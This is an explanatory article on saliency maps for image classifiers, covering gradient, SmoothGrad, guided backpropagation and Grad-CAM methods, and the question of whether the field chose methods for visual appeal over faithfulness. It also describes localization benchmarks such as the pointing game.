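# Visual appeal and object localization as standards for judging image saliency methods

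## What is a saliency map, and when is one right?

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, which takes a photograph and returns a label such as "gazelle". People usually view the map as a heatmap in which the bright pixels are the important ones. Researchers have made such maps for deep neural networks since about 2013, hoping to see why a network gave its answer and to catch right answers given for bad reasons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a model that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

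A saliency map is useful for this only if it is right about the network, which is hard to check. For years researchers judged maps by how crisp and sensible they looked, and by how well their high scores fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Then Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation, one of the methods with the best-looking maps, gives almost the same map after random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

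### From pixels to scores

A convolutional classifier is a stack of layers, and Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe a typical one in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The first layer slides small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. One filter's results across all positions form a feature map. Each value then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(x, 0) and so replaces negative values with zero. Max pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's maps, and so on.

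In the network of Zeiler and Fergus a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, in three colours, meets 96 filters of 7 by 7, and pooling leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Units in the second layer respond to corners and edges. By the fourth there are units for dogs' faces and birds' legs. After five such layers come fully connected ones, where every unit draws on every value in the layer before, and the last of these yields one number per class. That number is the logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

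$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. They used one label per photograph and no information about where the object was.

That information exists separately, as bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people draw around objects. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected boxes for a set of wildlife photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Between three and ten online workers marked every animal of a given kind in each image, and an algorithm merged their rectangles. Because precision varied between workers, the study used a loose standard, counting two boxes as a match if their overlap was at least half of the area they covered together. A rectangle around a standing animal also includes whatever is visible between its legs.

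### Maps from gradients

Let $x$ be an image and $x_i$ one of its pixel values. The gradient map (or vanilla gradient) comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the map takes the largest of the three values at each pixel, one for each colour channel. The reasoning behind the map starts with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives. Computing them takes one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the logit back through the layers to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used logits because a class's probability can also rise when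 the scores of other classes fall.

The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. Moving from $x=0$ to $x=2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x=2$ is 0.

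A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In the flat example it is still 2 × 0 = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with this. It compares the image with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from one to the other:

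$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With baseline 0 and input 2, the slope of the example function is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to the change in the output, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

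Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that when a map is multiplied by the input, a pixel with value 0 can never show up. If black is 0, a map for a black ball on a white background will leave the ball dark however much the network relied on it. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem. Multiplying by the input also makes the map look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the edges in the photograph.

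Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates at very small scales, and showed one case: they shifted an image by an amount invisible to a person, the classification stayed correct throughout, and the derivatives at a single pixel swung widely. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

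In the SmoothGrad paper, Smilkov et al. (2017) found noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range about right, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that averaging the signed derivatives over these copies estimates the exact gradient of a different function, the network after Gaussian smoothing. Averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

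### Three ways back through a ReLU

Two further methods alter the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet to show which part of an image activated a given unit. It runs the network in reverse, where it undoes the pooling, rectifies the signal, and applies the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps match those of computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two treatments of the ReLU into guided backpropagation.

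Suppose a ReLU received the value $z$ on the forward pass, and the signal $R$ now arrives from the layer above. The rules for what it hands down are:

- Gradient: pass $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0.
- DeconvNet: pass $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: pass $R$ if both $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0.

Three units are enough to tell them apart.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
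| Forward input $z$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Incoming signal $R$ | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 1 was active, and the −1 means that raising its activity would lower the class score. The gradient keeps this negative value, but DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard it. Unit 2 was off, so a small change in its input would not have changed the score, but DeconvNet still passes its 4 down. Sundararajan and colleagues describe DeconvNet as blocking inactive units too, which conflicts with the rule as both Simonyan and Springenberg give it. Guided backpropagation passes a value down only if the value is positive and the unit was active.

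Springenberg and colleagues designed guided backpropagation to stop negative signals from flowing backward through the network, which made the pictures much cleaner. They acknowledged that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation do not compute "a true gradient but rather an imputed version". A guided backpropagation map is therefore not the derivative of the logit, so any claim that it explains the model's output needs another justification. Wang and colleagues add that neither method can identify pixels that count against a class.

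### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Another family starts near the top of the network, where the feature maps are coarse but respond to things like heads and wheels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ down to a single number and computes the logit as a weighted sum of those averages. With $Z$ positions $(u,v)$ in a map, and the bias left out,

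$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{uv}$$

The inner sum on the right, $M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{uv}$, is the class activation map. Its average is the logit, so each position's share of the score can be read from the map. This requires a particular architecture, so Zhou and colleagues had to retrain existing networks without their fully connected layers, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

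Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights $w_k^c$ with averaged gradients, which any convolutional classifier can supply:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a CAM-type network, the two sets of weights are equal up to a constant factor. The outer ReLU keeps only regions that support the class. For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the resulting map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. This is fine enough to separate a cat from the dog beside it, but too coarse to show stripes or whiskers.

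Guided Grad-CAM adds the detail that Grad-CAM maps lack. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The resulting map has the fine lines of guided backpropagation and, like the Grad-CAM map, changes with the class being explained.

### Faithful or merely plausible

With this many methods, one photograph and one network can yield half a dozen different maps, so we need a standard for judging which are right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human. Their paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to images. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study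 on breast MRI, sets a demanding standard for faithfulness: a map should pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

Consider a classifier that recognises cows by grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains how one comes about: if most cows in the training photographs stand on grassland, detecting grass is a perfectly good way to get the label right. Something close to this happens in practice. Beery and colleagues gave photographs to a commercial recognition service, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an animal on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach it returned water, beach and seashore, and no cow. (This fits a reliance on pasture, though it does not establish which pixels mattered.)

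Suppose the pure grass classifier is given a photo of a cow in a meadow, and one saliency map highlights only the cow while another highlights only the meadow around it. The second map is faithful, because the classifier relies on the grass. Most people would still call the first a good explanation and the second a failure, and the first would also score higher for agreement with a human-drawn box around the cow. But someone who trusts the first map will wrongly expect the classifier to work on beaches. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

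They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the model has to lose information, so any method will be unfaithful to the model on some inputs, and counterexamples are easy to find. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### The missing answer key

The cow example is easy because it states what the classifier used. Nobody has that information for a real network. Anyone can read the weights, but Springenberg and colleagues' ImageNet network had nearly ten million of them, and no one can tell from reading them why the network classified a picture as a gazelle. Asking people to mark the correct map does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that humans cannot judge whether an interpretation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the interpretation.

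Perfect knowledge of the model would not remove all of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues observe that a map must divide one prediction among all the pixels, so infinitely many maps add up to the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example with the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), for which the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller value along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every order, averages the results, and gives each input half the credit. The methods can disagree even when the function is fully known, which is why Sarpong and Commey call the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks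 in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Experiments that alter the input give real evidence of what a network depends on. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the class probability at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's answer became "tennis ball", as a ball was still in view. But a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that a score may fall for that reason alone. They report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish artefacts of the altered image from faults in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness instead.

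One can also build a task that leaves little doubt about which pixels a model must use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the ground truth for real photographs "fundamentally ill-defined" and uses artificial images, made by pasting six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded Where's Waldo? scenes, with different scenes for training and testing. The models reached about 99 percent accuracy, so they were presumably using the shapes, though the accuracy doesn't prove it. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that when inserted objects stand out to the eye, attribution methods that pick up whatever stands out may look better than they are.

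Most of these options were unavailable or unconvincing when the main methods appeared, and researchers needed some way to choose among them. Smilkov and colleagues had "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation", so they followed earlier papers and inspected the maps by eye, favouring maps whose highlights lay on the object and off the background. Earlier in the paper, they had conceded that scattered, noisy-looking pixels might accurately describe how the network decides. Researchers who wanted a number could use the boxes people had drawn around objects. The ImageNet competition already used these boxes to score entrants on locating objects, and they were the only annotations needed for tests such as the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest pixel lands on the annotated object.

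## How did visual appeal shape the choice of saliency methods?

In the first saliency papers, Zeiler and Fergus wanted a diagnostic tool, because they thought that designing networks without understanding them came down to trial and error. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels by their influence on a class score. Neither group set out to make attractive pictures. Within a few years, though, researchers were treating noise in the maps as a problem in its own right and recommending new methods because they produced sharper pictures.

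### From diagnosis to cleaner pictures

Zeiler and Fergus tried DeconvNet on AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They saw that the first layer had filters for very coarse and very fine patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too sparsely. They shrank the first filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The new pictures were cleaner, and the redesigned network also classified images more accurately. The measured gain in accuracy is evidence for the redesign more than for the pictures that led to it.

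They also checked DeconvNet against their grey-square experiment. On three photographs, they recorded the activity of a feature map in the top convolutional layer as the square moved. Activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure shown in the DeconvNet picture, and they concluded that their other pictures were valid too. This is a reasonable test of location, but it used only three images and produced no score. The same examples show that an accurate picture of one feature map may not explain the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to some lettering, while the class probability depended most on the wheel.

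Simonyan and colleagues displayed gradient maps for randomly selected test images and expected the influential pixels to lie on the object. The only score they reported for the maps was for locating objects. Appearance played a smaller part, in a related experiment where they generated artificial images to maximise a class's logit. When they maximised the probability instead, they found the results "not visually prominent" and took this as confirmation that the logit was the better choice.

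Springenberg and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with earlier methods entirely by how the pictures looked. Their main question was whether networks need max pooling, and the numbers in their paper are classification errors, such as 9.08 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. DeconvNet undoes pooling with a record of where each maximum was. A network without pooling leaves no such record, so DeconvNet's pictures of the higher layers lacked sharp, recognisable structure. Guided backpropagation solved this problem. For a fairer comparison, they inserted pooling into the trained network and set the results of the gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation side by side. They found the difference in image quality striking. As a control, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave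 the cleaner pictures. They also called its reconstructions "significantly more accurate", but they had shown only that the pictures were sharper and reported no measure of accuracy.

In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad as a simple way to make gradient maps look sharper. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to fail on images with a uniform background. Smilkov's team also chose how much noise to add to the images by eye, looking for a balance between a sharp map and one that kept the structure of the original image. Judging a map by how well it keeps that structure is risky, because a copy of the photograph would meet the standard perfectly.

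"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" includes one comparison that tested more than how neat the maps looked. For photographs containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, the researchers subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other and coloured the difference. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best and guided backpropagation worst. The researchers left the reason open and acknowledged that SmoothGrad's sharpening might have a different cause from the one they proposed.

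### The same numbers, displayed differently

Displaying a saliency map requires turning its numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that this step can have a large effect on the impression the map gives.

One decision is whether to keep the sign of each pixel's gradient, which is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the class score. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive sign is evidence for the class. In photographs the sign depends on context. A white ball on a dark background tends to produce positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, though the network may recognise both as balls. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, but they also hide differences between maps. When Adebayo and colleagues reset a network's weights at random, Integrated Gradients maps still ranked the pixels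 much as before if the signs were ignored, but the correlation fell to about zero if the signs were kept.

Another decision is how to handle extreme values, since a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. Suppose the largest value in a map is 100, pixels on the object have values around 5, and the background is around 1. If 100 is white and 0 is black, the object has 5 percent of full brightness, and a viewer sees a black square with a few dots. Capping values at 10, and showing 10 as white, raises the object to 50 percent brightness but the background only to 10 percent. The object now stands out, although the network hasn't changed. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a cap at the 99th percentile and warn that without one a map may be almost entirely black.

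Averaging also removes speckle. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of noisy copies. Averaging leaves the network unchanged, but unlike recolouring, it changes the map's values. The result describes how the network behaves across variants of the photograph instead of on the exact photograph.

Adjusting how a map is displayed is not improper, since an unadjusted map can look like a black square. But it does mean that differences between two published maps partly reflect their display settings. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to control for this. Their method produced sparse maps, so they cut the competing maps down to the top 5 percent of values before comparing them.

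### Is the noise in the map or in the network?

Smoothing makes sense if the noise is a defect of the saliency map. Kim and colleagues found it troubling that researchers had built numerous methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had rigorously tested. One of those explanations, which Smilkov and colleagues had left open, was that the noise accurately reflects how the model makes its decision.

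To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. The patch carries no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch, and they concluded that such maps can be untruthful.

Another possible interpretation is that the gradient reflects a real sensitivity to the patch, but one that plays no part in telling one class from another. The patch never varied during training, so nothing trained the network to ignore changes there. In that case the map is accurate, and the mistake is to treat sensitivity as importance. Kim and colleagues caution that their result does not make all of the noise irrelevant.

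In a second experiment, they outlined the objects in 100 images and erased activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background. Erasing the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead over its nearest rival more than erasing the background's did. Yet when they looked at feature maps, the filters seemed to respond to the background about as readily as to the object, though they left it to others to quantify this. They proposed that gradient maps are noisy because networks carry irrelevant features forward through the ReLUs.

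Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, is a stricter variant of guided backpropagation. At a unit with activation $a$ and incoming signal $R$, it passes $R$ down only if $a \cdot R > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the $q$th percentile of these products in the layer. With $\tau = 0$, it equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, apart from a final step that removes negative values.

The choice of $q$ changes which parts of an image the network appears to use. On photographs of cabbage butterflies, values between 80 and 90 highlighted the butterfly along with flowers or grass, while values above 95 highlighted only the spots on the wings. Only the maps with lower values would lead a reader to think that the network used the surroundings. Kim and colleagues used 98 for their visual comparisons, and their appendix describes two more techniques for improving how the maps look.

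They measured much more than their predecessors. Some of their measures quantify neatness: the amount of attribution on the background, and total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Two others come closer to measuring which pixels a classifier needs. ROAR (remove and retrain) blanks the pixels that a map ranks highest, trains a new network on the damaged images, and records how far accuracy falls. KAR (keep and retrain) blanks the lowest-ranked pixels instead, which should leave accuracy high if the map is good. Lower scores are better on both.

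| Ranking of pixels | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad did best on both, with a clear lead on KAR. SmoothGrad was barely distinguishable from a random ranking, so its smoother maps brought almost no gain in finding pixels that a classifier needs. The networks and images were small, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

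Changing the network can also make its saliency map look cleaner. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the tiny change to an image that most increases the network's error and trains the network on the altered image. They plotted the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other features that a person would notice for adversarially trained ones. They only rescaled the values and clipped them at three standard deviations. Their explanation is that people ignore such tiny changes, so a network that learns to ignore them too ends up closer to human vision. If they are right, some of the noise in an ordinary network's map reflects how that network works, and a method that removes the noise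 hides that information.

Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about the human alignment of robust networks rest mostly on visualizations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) later quantified this alignment by comparing gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the resemblance increased with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested the reverse relationship in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022). They trained networks directly to have gradients that look right to people, and those networks became more robust. Clean gradients are therefore linked to at least one property of the network, its robustness.

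That link does not make a crisp map trustworthy. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021, as *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts, that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The softmax makes it easy to see how. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and it cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j + g)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j} = P_c$$

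Every probability stays the same, but the gradient of each logit shifts by $\partial g / \partial x$. With a suitable $g$, the gradient map could show nearly anything, including a crisp outline of the object. (This particular trick would not affect the plots of Tsipras and colleagues, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.)

The origin of the noise is still unsettled. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model, but uses SmoothGrad to smooth it out.

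### Asking other people

In most of these comparisons, the method's inventors did the judging. For Grad-CAM, however, Selvaraju and colleagues recruited outside judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

The first study used photographs containing exactly two kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard annotated collection. Four methods each produced a map for 90 pairs of image and category, making 360 maps. A group of 43 workers judged which of the two categories each map depicted, giving nine answers per map. Workers named the right category for 44.44 percent of guided backpropagation maps, 53.33 percent of DeconvNet maps and 61.23 percent of Guided Grad-CAM maps. Guessing would give 50 percent, so workers seem to have been unable to tell which class a guided backpropagation map was meant to explain.

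Selvaraju and colleagues noted that DeconvNet did better than guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation is "more aesthetically pleasing". This is a small but direct sign that a better-looking map can be less informative. Multiplying Grad-CAM by either method gave the same score, 61.23 percent. They built their combined method on guided backpropagation because its maps were generally less noisy and DeconvNet's had artefacts.

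A study of this kind can show that a map changes with the class and that people can read the change, but not that the network used the highlighted pixels. A program that found the cat and highlighted it without using the classifier would do very well in such a study.

The second study measured trust. Selvaraju and colleagues compared AlexNet with VGG-16, which is more accurate on PASCAL (a mean average precision of 79.09, against 69.20 for AlexNet), and used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked them to rate the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and +2 meant that it was clearly more reliable. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps.

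People could pick out the better network even though both had given the same answers. This would be very useful if it held in general, but the study compared only one pair of networks, and they differ in design as well as accuracy. Zeiler and Fergus had found aliasing in AlexNet. The workers may simply have preferred the network with the finer-looking maps, which was also the better one. Separating the two explanations would require a pair in which the worse network produces the finer-looking maps.

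Selvaraju and colleagues ran a separate test of faithfulness rather than treating these studies as evidence of it. They made an occlusion map of each image, much as Zeiler and Fergus had done with their grey square, and compared it with each method's saliency map by rank correlation. A value of 1 means that two maps rank the pixels in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Over 2,510 PASCAL images, Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.261, Grad-CAM 0.254, CAM 0.208 and guided backpropagation 0.168.

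Guided Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better than any other method in the comparison, which counts in its favour. However, all the correlations are weak, and adding the fine lines raised the correlation by only 0.007 over the coarse Grad-CAM map alone. Occlusion covers whole patches, so it can't measure fine detail well, and the small gain leaves the detail unsupported without showing that it is wrong. The occlusion maps also involved some judgement by eye. Selvaraju and colleagues tried masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and favoured 35 as a trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance.

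The paper also describes a case in which Grad-CAM maps pointed to a fault that others could confirm by counting images. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps suggested that it was using faces and hairstyles. The training images had come from a search engine, and a count showed that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent.

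Judgments of a saliency method can depend heavily on what researchers expect to see. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of practically zero. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, which they presented as robustness. Kim and colleagues made similar alterations but counted it a success when a map changed, because the network's prediction had changed. These standards are compatible if the first applies to the map for the original class and the second to the map for the new prediction. In both cases, though, the researchers approved of the map that looked right for its label.

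### Explanations that persuade

Using outside judges removes the inventor's bias but not the judges' own, a general problem that Herman (2017) describes in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations, so if those expectations are wrong, an evaluation by users will reward explanations that share the mistake.

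Wang and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that asks people to rate maps for a network's recognition of a bullmastiff, a breed of guard dog. Someone who knows little about dogs may prefer a map that highlights what all dogs have in common over one that highlights what distinguishes a bullmastiff, although the second would better explain why the network named that breed.

Herman expected the bias to grow over time. Only the highest-scoring methods would be published, other researchers would imitate them, and the field would drift towards whatever people like, perhaps without anyone knowing which features people were responding to. Herman's position paper reports no experiments and covers explanations of all kinds. Among other things, it proposes first producing the most faithful explanation possible and checking it numerically, then simplifying it for the reader. For example,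 a researcher could fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10. The equivalent for saliency maps would be to test the raw numbers before capping, smoothing or colouring them.

### Was there a selection pressure?

Herman's prediction suggests the hypothesis that the field selected saliency methods for their visual appeal. If the hypothesis is true, there must have been many variants, researchers must have chosen among them by looking at figures, and the chosen methods must have come into general use. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

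Adebayo and colleagues wrote in 2018 of an "abundance of competing methods", and more have appeared since. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists two descendants of SmoothGrad: NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad. Most methods also have settings, such as SmoothGrad's noise level or RectGrad's threshold, that produce different maps when changed.

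The papers themselves document well that saliency methods were chosen by how their figures looked. Example images were the main evidence offered for guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, names as a major limitation of visualization that interpretation typically rests on visual inspection by the people who developed the method. Appearance sometimes outweighed a measured result. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried absolute gradients in Grad-CAM, the localization error fell by about 1.5 percentage points, but the maps looked a bit worse, and they kept the original version. They also did so because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, which makes the localization score a poor measure of how well a method tells classes apart.

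The published papers cannot show which variants went unpublished, or why reviewers accepted some methods and rejected others. The publication bias Herman suggests is plausible here, but Herman did not measure it. Visual appeal also clearly did not determine every choice. Sundararajan and colleagues derived Integrated Gradients from axioms, and Grad-CAM's own maps are blurry.

Adebayo and colleagues described some of the methods they tested as widely deployed, and people gave appearance as at least one reason for using them. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits guided backpropagation with greater clarity and sharpness. The teaching text *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that SmoothGrad is slightly less precise about the individual image than the plain gradient, but recommends its maps as "more aligned with human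 expectations". It is harder to tell whether appearance was decisive. Guided backpropagation needs only a changed rule at the ReLUs, and Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so convenience may have mattered as much.

Choosing saliency methods for their looks would do harm only where the better-looking methods are less faithful to the model. Guided backpropagation may have been an early example. Of the five methods compared in the 2016 Grad-CAM paper, it had the lowest correlation with occlusion, and workers identified the class from its maps less often than they would have by guessing.

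## How do the pointing game and other localization tests work?

Localization tests score a saliency map by calculation instead of by a person's opinion. Each test measures how well the map for a class of object in the photograph agrees with a region that human annotators have marked. The tests differ in how much of the map they use. The pointing game uses a single pixel, the energy pointing game adds up the values of all the pixels, and the ImageNet localization test compares a box around the brightest part of the map with the box the annotators drew.

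### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to find out whether the map for a class picks out the right object in a crowded scene. It works as follows:

1. Choose a photograph and one of the classes that annotators found in it, and compute the map for that class. Because the experimenter supplies the true label, it makes no difference whether the network would have classified the photograph correctly.
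2. Find the pixel with the highest value.
3. Extend the annotated region by 15 pixels.
4. Count a hit if the pixel lies inside the extended region and a miss if it does not. If there are several objects of the class, any of them will do.
5. Compute the accuracy for each class $c$, and average over the classes:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_c = \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}$$

Averaging over classes gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A method that finds 900 of 1,000 people and 10 of 20 trains scores (90 + 50) / 2 = 70 percent, although it finds 89 percent of all objects.

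The 15-pixel tolerance accommodates coarse saliency maps. The CAM maps in the 2016 comparison were 7 cells across in their shorter dimension, so each cell covered about 32 pixels of the image and the peak could not be located more precisely than that. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) still uses the same tolerance for the same reason. The tolerance makes small objects much easier to hit. For example, an object 20 pixels square becomes a target 50 pixels square, with more than six times the area.

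Zhang and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) and 40,137 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. They marked objects with bounding boxes for VOC07 and with masks for COCO. A mask follows an object's outline, so it leaves out the background in the corners of a box.

The game is trivial when one large object dominates the photograph, so they also reported results for a subset of difficult images. An image counts as difficult for a class if the objects of that class cover less than a quarter of it and at least one other category is present. The second condition penalizes methods that produce the same map for every class. If a cat and a dog sit side by side, the highest pixel of that map can lie on only one of them, so the method scores one hit and one miss. In photographs of a single animal, the same method could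 score a hit every time.

The original game tests only classes that are present in the image, which Selvaraju and colleagues considered a gap. If a photograph contains no bird, a map for "bird" that highlights a zebra doesn't lower the score. In their version, the method produces maps for the network's five most likely classes and can reject a class if the map's highest value falls below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class counts as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent in this version, and the best method of Zhang and colleagues scored 60.30 percent. These scores aren't comparable with those from the original game, because a method can earn part of its score without locating anything.

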